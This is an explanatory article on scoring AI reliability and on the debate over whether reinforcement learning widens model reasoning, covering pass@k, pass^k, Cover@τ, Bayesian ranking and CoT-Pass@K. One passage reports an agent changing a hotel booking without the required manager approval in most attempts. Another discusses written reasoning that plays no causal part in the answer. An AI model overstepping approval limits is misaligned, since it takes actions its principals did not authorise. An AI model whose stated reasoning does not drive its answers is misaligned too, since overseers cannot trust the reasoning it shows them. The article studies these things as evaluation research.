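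Yano and colleagues also found that about 10% of the original airline and retail tasks were invalid. In some, the instructions didn't specify which of the customer's payment cards to use, so the agent had to guess. Such a task lowers pass^k more than it lowers pass@1. With two cards, a perfect agent would match the answer key half of the time, but it would match in all eight of eight trials only 0.4% of the time. The official scoring also had a flaw that inflated scores. It retried trials in which the agent returned an empty or malformed response, and left them out of the average if the problem persisted. Counting them as failures cut the airline score of a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, from 93.3% to 28.7%.

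Harder benchmarks still show a large gap between succeeding once and succeeding repeatedly. In τ-Banking, described on Sierra's *τ-knowledge* page, the agent has to find the relevant rules in a collection of 698 documents while talking to the customer. Thinkingbox, the benchmark that Milletarì and Kundu analysed, has 507 business tasks, and *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Guy, 2026) reports results on it for up to 20 attempts.

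| Benchmark | Model | One attempt | All k attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench retail | GPT-4o | 61.2% | under 25% (k = 8) |
| τ-Banking | GPT-5.2 | 25.5% | 9.3% (k = 4) |
| τ-Banking | GPT-5.5 | 37.4% | 20.6% (k = 4) |
| Thinkingbox | Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% (k = 20) |
| Thinkingbox | Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% (k = 20) |

Claude Opus 5 leads Kimi-K3 by nine points on a single attempt and by 30 points when all 20 attempts must succeed. On τ-Banking, newer models have passed GPT-5.5's average. Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* page lists Qwen3.8 Max first, at 51.3%, but it doesn't report pass^k, so it doesn't show whether reliability has also risen.

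Pass^k can also detect improvements that pass@k misses. Kundu and Milletarì (2026) report in *ThinkingBox*, a post for Microsoft, that 50 steps of reinforcement learning raised the number of Thinkingbox tasks Qwen3.8-27B passed in all 20 attempts from 38 to 107, while its pass@20 barely changed. One task was a request to change a $1,450 hotel booking, which required a manager's approval. Before training, the model made the change without approval in 15 of 20 attempts, but after training it left the booking unchanged every time.

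In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times each on 26 verified τ-bench airline tasks and on GAIA, a set of 165 research and file-handling tasks for general assistants. Accuracy rose a lot over those two years, but consistency remained low. Their measure of outcome consistency is the average of (2p − 1)² over tasks, which is 0 when p is one half and 1 when p is either 0 or 1. A model that fails every task every time therefore scores 1 on this measure, though it would score 0 on pass^k. Giving credit for consistent failure may partly explain why small models often did as well on consistency as large ones, though Rabanser and colleagues attribute it to large models having more ways to approach a task.

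### Cover@τ

Pass@k and pass^k each reduce a benchmark's success rates to one number. In *Beyond Pass@k*, Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) propose showing more of the distribution by plotting Cover@τ, the share of problems that a model solves with a success rate of at least τ. The threshold τ lies between 0 and 1 and is unrelated to τ-bench. For the erratic model in the example above, Cover@τ is 100% up to τ = 0.5 and zero beyond it. For the steady model, it is 50% at every threshold above zero.

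The area under each curve is 0.5, which is the pass@1 of both models. The area equals pass@1 for any model because a problem with success rate p counts towards Cover@τ at every threshold from 0 to p, so averaging over problems gives an area equal to the average success rate.

Pass@k is a weighted version of the same area. The slope of 1 − (1 − τ)^k is k(1 − τ)^(k−1), so adding up that slope from 0 to p gives the problem's pass@k. Averaged over problems, this becomes

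pass@k = ∫ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) · Cover@τ dτ, for τ from 0 to 1.

When k = 1, the weight is the same at every threshold. As k grows, the weight concentrates near zero. At k = 10, 89% of it falls on thresholds below 0.2, and at k = 100, more than 99% falls below 0.05. Pass@100 therefore barely distinguishes a model that solves a problem 10% of the time from one that solves it 90% of the time. The same derivation works for pass^k with the weight kτ^(k−1), which is the mirror image of the pass@k weight. At k = 10, 89% of that weight falls on thresholds above 0.8.

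If one model's Cover@τ curve is at least as high as another's everywhere, its pass@k is at least as high for every k. When the curves cross, the ranking depends on the threshold τ. Dragoi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with several reinforcement learning methods and tested the resulting models on problems of a kind not used in training. On OMEGA, a mathematics benchmark, the models trained with GRPO and GSPO were almost level at pass@1, with 17.9% and 18.0%. The GRPO model solved more problems in at least 20% of attempts (22.7% to 20.3% at τ = 0.2), but the GSPO model solved more in at least 80% of attempts (15.4% to 12.0% at τ = 0.8).

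Cover@τ needs many attempts per problem because it depends on whether each problem's estimated success rate reaches the threshold τ. If an evaluator sets the threshold at 0.8 and makes only five attempts, a problem counts as covered when at least four succeed. A problem with a true success rate of 0.7 will then be wrongly counted as covered 53% of the time.

### Ranking models on 30 questions

Many comparisons of reasoning models use very short tests. The AIME has 30 questions across both of a year's papers, so each question is worth 3.3 points. For *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine small models 20 times each on three mathematics tests, changing only the random seed. They report that pass@1 had a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points across seeds.

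The upper end of that range, 15 points, is hard to believe as a standard deviation. If the answers to the 30 questions are independent, the standard deviation of a single run is at most 9.1 points, which occurs when every question has a 50% success rate. The 15 points are probably closer to the gap between the best and worst runs. Even so, two runs of the same model can easily differ by more than the improvements that papers announce. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that the gains several groups reported on the 2024 AIME from further training one 1.5-billion-parameter model fell within the range that the original model covered by chance. They recommend averaging at least ten runs, which would reduce the worst-case standard deviation from 9.1 points to 2.9. Averaging over seeds doesn't remove every source of variation. Moving one model between five computing clusters changed its AIME score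 by up to 8 points.

Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, argue that pass@k makes this problem worse and that evaluators should stop ranking models by it. They propose a Bayesian estimate instead. Before any attempts, it treats every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely (a uniform prior). After c successes in N attempts, the estimate for a problem is

m = (c + 1) / (N + 2),

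and the model's score is the average of m over the problems. A problem with no successes in ten attempts gets 1/12, or 8.3%, and not zero.

When every model makes the same number of attempts, N, at each problem, this method ranks models exactly as average accuracy does, because the score equals average accuracy multiplied by N/(N + 2), plus 1/(N + 2). The method adds a measure of uncertainty. If the estimate for a problem is m, its variance is m(1 − m)/(N + 3), and an evaluator can use these variances to calculate a credible interval, a range that contains the true score with a stated probability. For example, if two models each make ten attempts at each of 30 problems and all their estimates are close to 50%, each score has a standard deviation of about 2.5 percentage points. One model then has to lead by about 5.9 points before the probability that it is really better reaches 95%.

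Hariri and colleagues tested the method on simulated models, each a set of 30 biased coins with known success rates. Average accuracy produced the correct ranking in fewer trials than pass@2, pass@4 or pass@8, but models with similar success rates still took many trials to separate. Two simulated models with true averages of 60.8% and 62.1% were ranked correctly 84% of the time after 80 trials per question, and 95% of the time after about 200. They then ran real models 80 times on four mathematics competitions. On HMMT 2025, the ranking by average accuracy settled after 44 trials on average, compared with about 70 for the best version of pass@k. On BrUMO 2025, the figures were 27 and 49.

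The experiments with real models are weaker evidence than they look, because they treated the ranking by average accuracy (pass@1) over all 80 trials as the correct one. Pass@8 measures something else, so pass@8 estimates need not converge on that ranking. The simulation is more convincing because all the scores eventually agreed on one ranking, and pass@k took longer to reach it. Pass@k is therefore an inefficient way to find out which model has the higher average accuracy, but someone who needs to know which model is more likely to find a proof in 100 attempts still has to estimate pass@100.

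The intervals also cover only the uncertainty about a model's performance on the particular questions in the test, so they shrink to nothing as the number of attempts grows, even if the test has only 30 questions. Of the two models that tie at pass@1, the erratic one's score on a 30-question test varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 9.1 points. The steady one gets the same score every time, so averaging more runs can't improve the estimate, but its score would vary with the same standard deviation across different sets of 30 questions drawn from the same source. A narrow interval on one competition is weak evidence of the ranking on another. In the results of Hariri and colleagues, gpt-oss-20b at its medium reasoning setting came fourth of 20 models on the 2025 AIME and twelfth on BrUMO.

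### Matching the score to the use

Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, objects in *Pass@k is Mostly Bunk* that pass@k can make almost any agent look good. A twenty-sided die that "passes" when it lands on 20 has a pass@25 of 72% and a pass@100 of 99.4%, although it fails 95% of the time. Brooker argues that people who use agents tolerate fewer failures than this and often need several steps in a row to work. Brooker makes an exception for simple tasks with a reliable evaluator and no person in the loop, which roughly describes the proof checker case.

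Pass@1 is a reasonable guide when a person reviews each answer before using it, as with most coding assistants, because the reviewer spends time on every failed attempt. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it works alone.

Pass^k is the better score for an unattended agent, but it is easy to misread as the share of customers who get what they want. If 1,000 customers each make one request, the expected number of failures depends only on pass@1, so the erratic and steady models would each fail about 500 of them. The steady model's advantage is that it always fails on the same kinds of request, so a company can identify them, send them to its staff and let the agent handle the rest. The company can't divide the work this way with the erratic model, because there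 is no kind of request that it handles reliably.

Most benchmarks use too few attempts to establish that an agent is safe to leave alone with a task. An agent with a success rate of 86% will pass 20 out of 20 attempts about 5% of the time. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is at least 99% takes about 300 attempts without a failure. Repeating an identical task also leaves out some of the variation that real customers introduce. Rabanser and colleagues found that rewording the instructions without changing their meaning lowered some models' accuracy considerably.

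For dangerous capabilities, succeeding once matters more than succeeding every time. If someone wants a working software exploit and can test each candidate, 99 failures hardly matter as long as the hundredth attempt works. The relevant score is pass@k, with k set to the number of attempts an attacker could make rather than the number the evaluator made. Even with a 1% success rate per attempt, an attacker who can make 500 attempts has an over 99% chance of succeeding at least once. In the jailbreaking data that Schaeffer and colleagues analysed, every harmful prompt eventually worked on Llama 3 8B.

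A test with no successes is weak evidence of safety. If a model fails all ten attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, because a model with that rate would fail all ten about 5% of the time. After 100 failures the upper limit is 3%, and at that rate an attacker who made another 100 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

Pass@k deserves more weight here if the attacker has a verifier. An attacker can run an exploit and see within seconds whether it works. A laboratory protocol for a pathogen might take weeks and scarce materials to test, and someone without training may not be able to tell why it failed. That person can make only a few useful attempts, so pass@k with k at or near 1 describes the risk better. The provider may also notice failed attempts and close the account.

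The same arithmetic applies when the event counted is a harmful act by the agent itself rather than a success. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety violations out of their overall reliability score because averaging would hide the harm done by an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%.

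## Base models that overtake their reinforcement-trained versions

On Thinkingbox, reinforcement learning raised an agent's pass@1 but left its pass@20 almost unchanged. On mathematics problems, the base model (the model before this training) can even score higher than the trained version when both get enough attempts. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) started a long debate about this pattern. In it, Yue, Chen and colleagues sampled models before and after training, up to 1,024 times per problem, and concluded that training makes a model more reliable at finding solutions it could already reach but gives it no new reasoning abilities.

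### Training on right and wrong answers

The reinforcement-trained versions are trained using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model attempts each training problem several times, and an automatic check, such as an answer key or unit tests, gives each attempt a reward of 1 or 0. An update then makes the rewarded attempts more likely and the others less likely, without anyone having to write out or grade the reasoning.

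This process maximizes the average reward, which is the average success rate p over the training problems, or pass@1. Raising p from 0 to 0.5% on one problem therefore adds as much reward as raising it from 90% to 90.5% on another. At pass@1,000, the first change takes a problem from never solved to almost always solved, while the second has virtually no effect.

Most of the models in this debate were trained with GRPO (group relative policy optimization). For each problem, GRPO samples a group of attempts, subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly the update raises or lowers the probability of that attempt. If one attempt in a group of eight is correct, its advantage is 2.65 and each wrong attempt gets −0.38. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero, and the problem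 has no direct effect on that update.

### How the comparison worked

For mathematics, Yue and colleagues mainly compared the base versions of Qwen2.5 (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters) and Llama-3.1-8B with versions that another group had trained by GRPO on GSM8K and MATH problems, with no other fine-tuning in between. The six test sets ranged from GSM8K to the 2024 AIME. They also tested programming models on LiveCodeBench, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, and a vision model on problems with diagrams. In those two areas, the starting models had already been fine-tuned, usually to follow instructions.

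Yue and colleagues sampled both versions at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95, with up to 16,384 tokens per attempt. They sampled 128 attempts per problem on most of the larger test sets and 1,024 on the AIME and AMC (another American competition). Both versions received the same prompt. Evaluators usually show a base model a few solved problems, because otherwise it often answers in the wrong format, but Yue and colleagues left these out so that they could not affect the reasoning.

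Leaving worked examples out of the base model's prompt probably makes the gain at pass@1 look larger. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, found that worked examples alone raised a base model's accuracy on GSM8K from 39.6% to 74.8%, nearly the 76.0% that the trained version scored without them. They helped less on the harder MATH-500, raising accuracy from 36.0% to 45.2%, compared with 61.4% after training. But the lack of examples can hardly explain why the base model scores higher at large k, since it puts the base model at a disadvantage.

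### The crossing curves

The trained models were ahead with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as k grew into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. Two models known for strong AIME results, Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, started nearly 30 points above their base models on the 2024 AIME but still fell behind as k increased. The curves for programming and for problems with diagrams had similar shapes. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) later called this pattern "pass@k inversion".

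Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, an olympiad-level collection, and tested it on 821 others. The scores below are percentages at different points in one GRPO run.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
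| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

After 150 steps, pass@1 on the test problems had more than doubled, while pass@256 had dropped by 0.8 points, or about seven problems. Between steps 150 and 450, pass@1 rose by 16.4 points on the training problems but only 3.2 on the test problems, and pass@256 on the test problems fell by another 4.4 points. Much of the later training seems to have fitted the model to the training problems.

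The paper's claim that base models "consistently surpass" trained ones is too strong for some of its results. Yue and colleagues compared six training algorithms, and three of them (PPO, RLOO and Reinforce++) matched or slightly beat the base model's pass@256 on Omni-MATH. All six did the same on MATH-500, but the base model already scored 96.2%, which left little room for a difference.

### Two problems are enough for a crossing

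Suppose a benchmark has two problems. The base model solves problem A in 30% of attempts and problem B in 2%. Training raises the success rate on A to 90% and lowers it on B to 0.1%.

| Attempts | Base model, A | Base model, B | Base model, average | Trained model, A | Trained model, B | Trained model, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 2% | 16% | 90% | 0.1% | 45% |
| 10 | 97% | 18% | 58% | over 99.9% | 1% | 50% |
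| 100 | over 99.9% | 87% | 93% | over 99.9% | 10% | 55% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 63% | 82% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The curves cross at seven attempts. By then the base model usually solves A too, so the trained model's large improvement on A barely affects the comparison, and its small decline on B puts it behind. At 10,000 attempts the two models are level again because the trained model can still solve B, though it needs about 20 times as many attempts as the base model.

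If the base model overtakes the trained model at a given k, that is evidence that training lowered the success rate on some problems the base model rarely solved. It does not show that the trained model can no longer solve them, or that training added nothing, since a model could become able to solve some problems while losing a larger number.

### From the curves to a limit on reasoning

Yue and colleagues go further and describe the base model as an upper bound on what RLVR can achieve. That conclusion depends on several claims besides the crossing:

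- The crossing is general, and not a feature of a few models or benchmarks.
- The trained model solves nothing that the base model can't solve.
- The trained model's solutions are ones the base model would also write.
- Solving a problem once in hundreds of attempts shows an ability to reason about it.

Base models often overtake their reinforcement-trained versions as k grows, but not always. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two newer models, Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT, and sampled them up to 1,024 times per problem. Training most often raised pass@1 and lowered pass@1,024, especially in mathematics, but it raised coverage on a planning puzzle that the base models rarely solved. The effect also depended on the training data. Qwen's coverage of CodeContests moved in one direction after training on mathematics alone and in the other when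 5,000 programming problems were added.

Some reported crossings depend on very few problems. On the 2026 AIME, *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports a pass@32 of 36.7% for a base model, 30.0% and 26.7% for two trained versions, and 36.7% for a third. The test has 30 questions, so the base model leads the first two by only two and three problems.

Yue and colleagues listed the problems each version solved at least once, to check whether the trained model solved anything new. On the 2024 AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems and the trained version solved 19, all among those 23. Of about 50 consecutive LiveCodeBench problems, the earlier version solved 23 and the trained version solved 20, including one the earlier version missed. These lists fit the claim that training adds little, but they are short. Four AIME problems were solved by only one version,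 and if each version had been equally likely to be the one that solved each problem, the same version would have solved all four an eighth of the time.

Yue and colleagues compared how the solutions were written using perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a model. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so a perplexity of 2 is equivalent, on average, to a choice between two equally likely tokens at each step. They took two AIME problems, drew 16 solutions to each from both the base model and the trained model, and computed the base model's perplexity on all of them. The trained model's solutions had about the same perplexity as the base model's own lowest-perplexity solutions. They concluded that the base model was already likely to write such solutions.

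Two problems are a small sample, and an average over tokens can obscure a few very unlikely ones. Suppose a solution is 1,000 tokens long and the base model gives ten of them a probability of 0.001 each instead of 0.5. Its perplexity rises by only 6%, but its probability of writing the solution falls by a factor of about 10^27.

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) suggests that the change from reinforcement training is concentrated in a few decisions. Its experiments used a hybrid in which the trained model's choice replaced that of the base model, Qwen3-4B, in 4% to 5% of decisions. This raised pass@1 on the 2024 AIME from 12.5% to 23.1%, matching the trained model, and recovered at least 84% of the gain on the exams from three other years. With the larger Qwen3-8B, the hybrid came within about a point of the trained model at pass@1, and its pass@256 was higher than either model's. Improving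 pass@1 therefore does not seem to require losing coverage.

Cheng and colleagues drew 16 solutions to each of 240 questions from Qwen before training and another 16 after, then used a language model to group the solutions by approach. The average number of approaches per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, which fits the idea that training narrows the range. But 12.7% of the trained model's solutions used an approach that did not appear in the base model's 16. On one programming question, for example, every base model solution compared all pairs of positions, while 11 of the trained model's 16 used binary search. This doesn't prove that the approach was new to the model, because an approach that the base model takes 4% of the time would be missing from 16 samples about half the time.

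Yue and colleagues also tested two simpler explanations. The first is that sampling both versions at temperature 0.6 unfairly restricts the trained one, whose outputs vary less. When they raised its temperature until its outputs were about as varied as the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's at large k. The second is that no kind of training could beat a base model at large k. They tested this with distillation, in which a model learns to imitate a stronger model's solutions. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B distilled from the much larger DeepSeek-R1, stayed clearly above its base model at every k. Pass@k can therefore detect an improvement from training, though distillation, unlike RLVR, had the advantage of a strong teacher's solutions.

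### Blind guessing

The claim that solving a problem once shows reasoning ability is hardest to defend in mathematics, where the grader checks only the final answer. Blind guessing reaches 12% on the AIME at k = 128 and 64% at k = 1,024. On four-option questions, it reaches 90% at k = 8. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, a base model reached 100% on GPQA Diamond, whose questions all have four options.

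Guessing alone can make the pass@k curves cross. Suppose neither model understands an AIME problem, and the base model's answers are spread evenly over the 1,000 possible values while the trained model always gives the same wrong answer. At k = 1,024, the base model has a 64% chance of getting credit for the problem, and the trained model has none. Real models don't guess evenly, so the chance of guessing a given problem's answer on one attempt could be much higher or lower than one in 1,000. But training usually makes a model's answers less varied, so lucky guesses will tend to help the base model more.

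Dragoi and colleagues give an example from OMEGA, where one type of probability question has only 30 possible answers. With 8,192 attempts per question, the base model solved every one. Guessing at random among the 30 answers would solve about 99% of the questions within 136 attempts each.

Guessing can exaggerate a crossing, but it doesn't explain every one. Programming problems are nearly impossible to solve by guessing, and results on them are mixed. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model stayed about 10% ahead of its starting point on LiveCodeBench at every k from 1 to 1,024, but Yue and colleagues found base models catching up on LiveCodeBench as well. Outside programming, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *INFUSER*, left out multiple-choice questions because guessing inflates pass@k on them. Their trained model stayed ahead up to k = 128 on four mathematics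 sets, but on BBEH, a set of hard general reasoning tasks, the curves crossed at k = 4.

### Checking the reasoning by hand

Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection and read the solutions to problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts, where lucky answers matter most. For the AIME, they first removed problems that looked easy to guess. They had the 7-billion-parameter base model answer each problem repeatedly without reasoning, and dropped the problem if the model was right occasionally but less than 5% of the time. This left 18 of the 30 problems. The table shows how many of the rarely solved problems had at least one correct answer with sound reasoning.

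| Test | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 24 of 25 | 23 of 25 |
| AIME 2024, after filtering | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Mathematics with diagrams | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

The base model solved seven AIME problems in this group, but Yue and colleagues left one out because its solutions skipped too many steps to judge. The counts show that the base model's rare successes are not all luck, though they are less informative about how often luck is involved. With five out of six, the true share of successes not due to luck could be as low as 36%.

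Sound reasoning is also hard to define. The paper prints two of the base model's AIME solutions, selected by hand from 2,048 attempts, as examples of its ability. One is entirely correct. The other calculates how many residents of a town own all four of certain items. After two failed attempts, it sets up the right equation but uses 1,924 for a sum that should be 2,024 and 805 for one that should be 905. The two errors cancel, so the solution reaches the correct answer, 73. A reader interested in the method might accept this solution, but a strict grader would reject it.

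### CoT-Pass@K

Two months after the paper by Yue and colleagues, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argued that the problem lay with pass@k itself. It proposed CoT-Pass@K, which uses the usual pass@k estimator but counts an attempt as a success only if both the final answer and the chain of thought are correct.

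Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, its RLVR-trained version, on five mathematics tests. The base model again caught up on ordinary pass@k, but the trained model led on CoT-Pass@K at every K up to 1,024 on the 2024 and 2025 AIME. The 2025 result is more convincing because that exam came out after the base model's training data was collected. The advantage was less clear on MATH-500 and AMC 2023, where the base model soon found sound solutions too. The trained model showed no improvement on Minerva, where Yue and colleagues had measured their 9-point gap. Wen and colleagues suggest this is because Minerva has many physics problems and free-form answers, while DAPO's training used only mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

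Wen and colleagues had too many solutions to read by hand, so they used an 8-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, to judge the reasoning. The model checked each solution several times, and they reported results under three rules, which required approval from at least one check, a majority, or all of them. They also checked some of the model's verdicts on the hardest problems by hand.

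At large K, a judge's rare mistakes add up, as any verifier's do. If ten of the base model's 1,024 attempts reach the right answer through flawed reasoning and the judge accepts each with a probability of 10%, the base model has a 65% chance of getting credit for a problem it never properly solved. Such false acceptances would favour the base model, so they can't explain the trained model's lead, but false rejections could. If the base model has only one sound solution among its 1,024 attempts and the judge rejects it because it is badly written, the problem counts as unsolved. Base models tend to write less tidily, so a fair comparison requires measuring the judge's rate of false rejections separately for each model.

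### What the theorem proves

Wen and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect RLVR to improve reasoning even though it rewards only answers. Let q be the share of attempts with correct reasoning, α the chance of a right answer when the reasoning is correct, and β the chance when it is flawed. Their main assumption is that α is greater than β. If the group of attempts is large, the average GRPO advantage is

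(1 − q)(α − β) / σ for correct reasoning and −q(α − β) / σ for flawed reasoning,

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. The first is positive and the second negative, so on average an update makes correct reasoning more likely. With q = 0.2, α = 0.9 and β = 0.1, for example, the averages are +1.46 and −0.36.

These averages include both right and wrong answers. GRPO gives a flawed solution that happens to reach the right answer the same advantage as a sound one. In the example, 26% of attempts reach the right answer, and 69% of those have sound reasoning. If training only made every correct attempt more likely by the same factor, it could raise accuracy to 100%, but the share of correct attempts with sound reasoning would still be 69%. The theorem is therefore compatible with the view that RLVR only reweights solutions the base model already had. It also concerns training problems,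 and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't guarantee better reasoning on new ones.

Their measurements go further than the theorem. When they repeated the DAPO training, the share of correct answers with sound reasoning rose steadily but slowly. Simple reweighting within each problem would not produce this rise. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training problems correctly almost every time, but a substantial fraction of those answers still had flawed reasoning.

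The assumption that α is greater than β fails if the model doesn't use its written reasoning to reach the answer. In that case α and β are equal, and training gives correct reasoning no advantage. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested for this by cutting off a model's reasoning at each token, making it answer immediately, and comparing the probability of its final answer with the probability after the full reasoning. If the difference is near zero throughout, the model had settled on its answer before it began to write.

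Researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B with RLVR on 40 puzzle and reasoning tasks. Accuracy improved, but the importance of the written reasoning fell on 19 of the tasks, and on 18 it ended close to zero. They then trained the model again on the same tasks without letting it reason first. Training without reasoning worked about as well on tasks where the reasoning had ended up both unimportant and too vague for another model to follow. On the other tasks, accuracy was 18 points higher when the model was trained with reasoning.

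This evidence comes from a small model, mostly on tasks unlike competition mathematics, and the reasoning did become more important on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points. Still, it shows a gap in CoT-Pass@K, which would give full credit to a correct chain of thought that had no influence on the answer.

### Where coverage is lost and accuracy is gained

Zhou's explanation for the lost coverage begins with how GRPO compares attempts in groups. Zhou classifies problems by the base model's success rate and predicts that the losses will fall on "boundary" problems, which the base model solves in roughly 0.2% to 10% of attempts. On a problem with a 1% success rate, a group of eight attempts contains no success 92% of the time. All the advantages are then zero, so nothing reinforces the rare correct solution. Meanwhile, updates from easier problems change the same parameters and make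 the model's outputs less varied, so the correct solution may become too unlikely to appear before training rewards it. Training regularly reinforces correct solutions to problems that the base model often solves, and problems that it never solves have no coverage to lose.

Zhou tested this by excluding training problems from the normal update if the base model had failed all eight attempts at them. For those problems, a penalty kept the trained model close to the base model instead. Over three training runs, ordinary GRPO scored 25.1% at pass@1 and 68.3% at pass@256 on the Omni-MATH test problems, while the modified version scored 29.0% and 73.0%. The base model's pass@256 was 69.1%. In a separate set of 3,000 problems, ordinary GRPO lowered pass@256 on boundary problems by 39 points, and the modified version left it about the same.

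The mechanism is plausible, and it would predict the fall in pass@256 on training problems in Yue and colleagues' run. Zhou's figures are harder to rely on. One of the three ordinary GRPO runs matches Yue and colleagues' published pass@1 and pass@256 to the decimal on both test sets, although Zhou describes a much longer run with larger batches. Zhou also reports that ordinary GRPO lost an average of 201 problems overall and 654 boundary problems, which can't both be right if the counts refer to the same set. Until someone repeats the experiment, it supports the explanation only weakly.

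Du and colleagues found 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, using greedy decoding, got wrong before training but solved afterwards. They then sampled the base model 64 times on each problem. Its pass@1 was 23.5%, its pass@8 was 78%, and it solved all 29 within 64 attempts. In this case, the apparent new ability was a higher success rate on problems the base model could already sometimes solve.

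In another experiment by Du and colleagues, a short training run on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct raised the share of answers that were both correct and in the required format from 5.0% to 17.5%. Accuracy regardless of format rose only from 27.5% to 30.8%, so much of the apparent improvement came from putting answers in a form the grader could read, rather than from better mathematics. After 2,000 further training steps, accuracy regardless of format reached 40.8%.

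The test with 29 problems supports Yue and colleagues' view only for fairly easy problems. Greedy decoding gives a single answer, so it often fails on problems that a model solves a quarter of the time, and most of the 29 were like that. A problem that the base model solves once in 10,000 attempts, or never, would be a much harder test of whether RLVR can teach a model something new.

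## Training that makes new problems solvable: puzzles and tool-using agents

Problems that a base model almost never solves are a better test of whether reinforcement learning can teach it something new. Researchers have looked for such problems in invented puzzles and in tasks for tool-using agents. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to answer questions with a search tool. They concluded that training extended what the agent could do, whereas Yue and colleagues had concluded the opposite for mathematics.

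### Attempts and rounds

In each round, an agent runs a search, reads the result and decides what to do next. Zhai and colleagues therefore use PASS@(k,T), the probability that at least one of k independent runs succeeds when each run may use at most T rounds of interaction. They apply the usual pass@k estimator to runs with that limit. At T = 0 the agent has no tools, and the score is ordinary pass@k.

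A bridge question, such as "What is the nationality of the director of Film ...", needs two searches in order, because the second search uses the director's name found by the first. An agent limited to one search per run can't write the second query, so in principle 1,000 one-search runs can't replace one run with two searches. Comparison questions, such as which of two named people was born first, also need two searches, but the question gives both names, so neither search depends on the other.

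The base agent solved 67 of 100 bridge questions within 64 runs when each run had one search, and 76 when each run had two. It may have already known some directors or guessed some nationalities. Each question also had only ten paragraphs to search, so one query could sometimes find the second paragraph directly.

Extra rounds can even lower the score. Zhai and colleagues sampled new runs for each T, and on comparison questions the base agent's success rate in a single run fell from 31.6% with two rounds to 18.6% with five, presumably because it sometimes kept searching when it should have answered. Their proof that PASS@(k,T) never falls as T rises assumes that an agent ignores rounds it doesn't need.

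### Five problems gained, one lost

Zhai and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same 200 questions, half of them bridge and half comparison. They trained one with GRPO, rewarding only a correct final answer, and the other with supervised fine-tuning to imitate one expert solution per question. They ran every model 64 times on 100 test problems in each of three categories, with up to five searches per run. The third category, mathematics problems without a search tool, was a control because the training included no mathematics. The table shows how many problems each model solved at least once, with gains and losses relative to the base model.

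| Category | Base model | Reinforcement learning | Gained, lost | Supervised | Gained, lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 84 | 84 | 3, 3 | 89 | 5, 0 |
| Comparison questions | 82 | 86 | 5, 1 | 85 | 5, 2 |
| Bridge questions | 77 | 81 | 5, 1 | 73 | 3, 7 |

The main claim rests on the bridge questions, where reinforcement learning gained five problems and lost one. If training had made no difference, each of those six problems would have been equally likely to be gained or lost, and a split at least this uneven would occur 22% of the time (exact two-sided sign test). Such splits arise easily, as in the control category, where the supervised model gained five mathematics problems and lost none although it had trained only on search questions.

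The counts also don't support the claim that the gain is specific to questions where one search depends on another, because the split on comparison questions was the same. Together, the two categories had ten questions gained and two lost. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 4% of the time, which is some evidence that training helped with search questions in general.

The trained agent's advantage over the base agent on bridge questions did not depend on a second search. At 64 runs, it led 9 to 3 with no searches, 71 to 67 with one, and 80 to 76 with two. If training had mainly taught the agent to chain searches together, its lead should have grown when a second search became available, but it stayed at 4 points.

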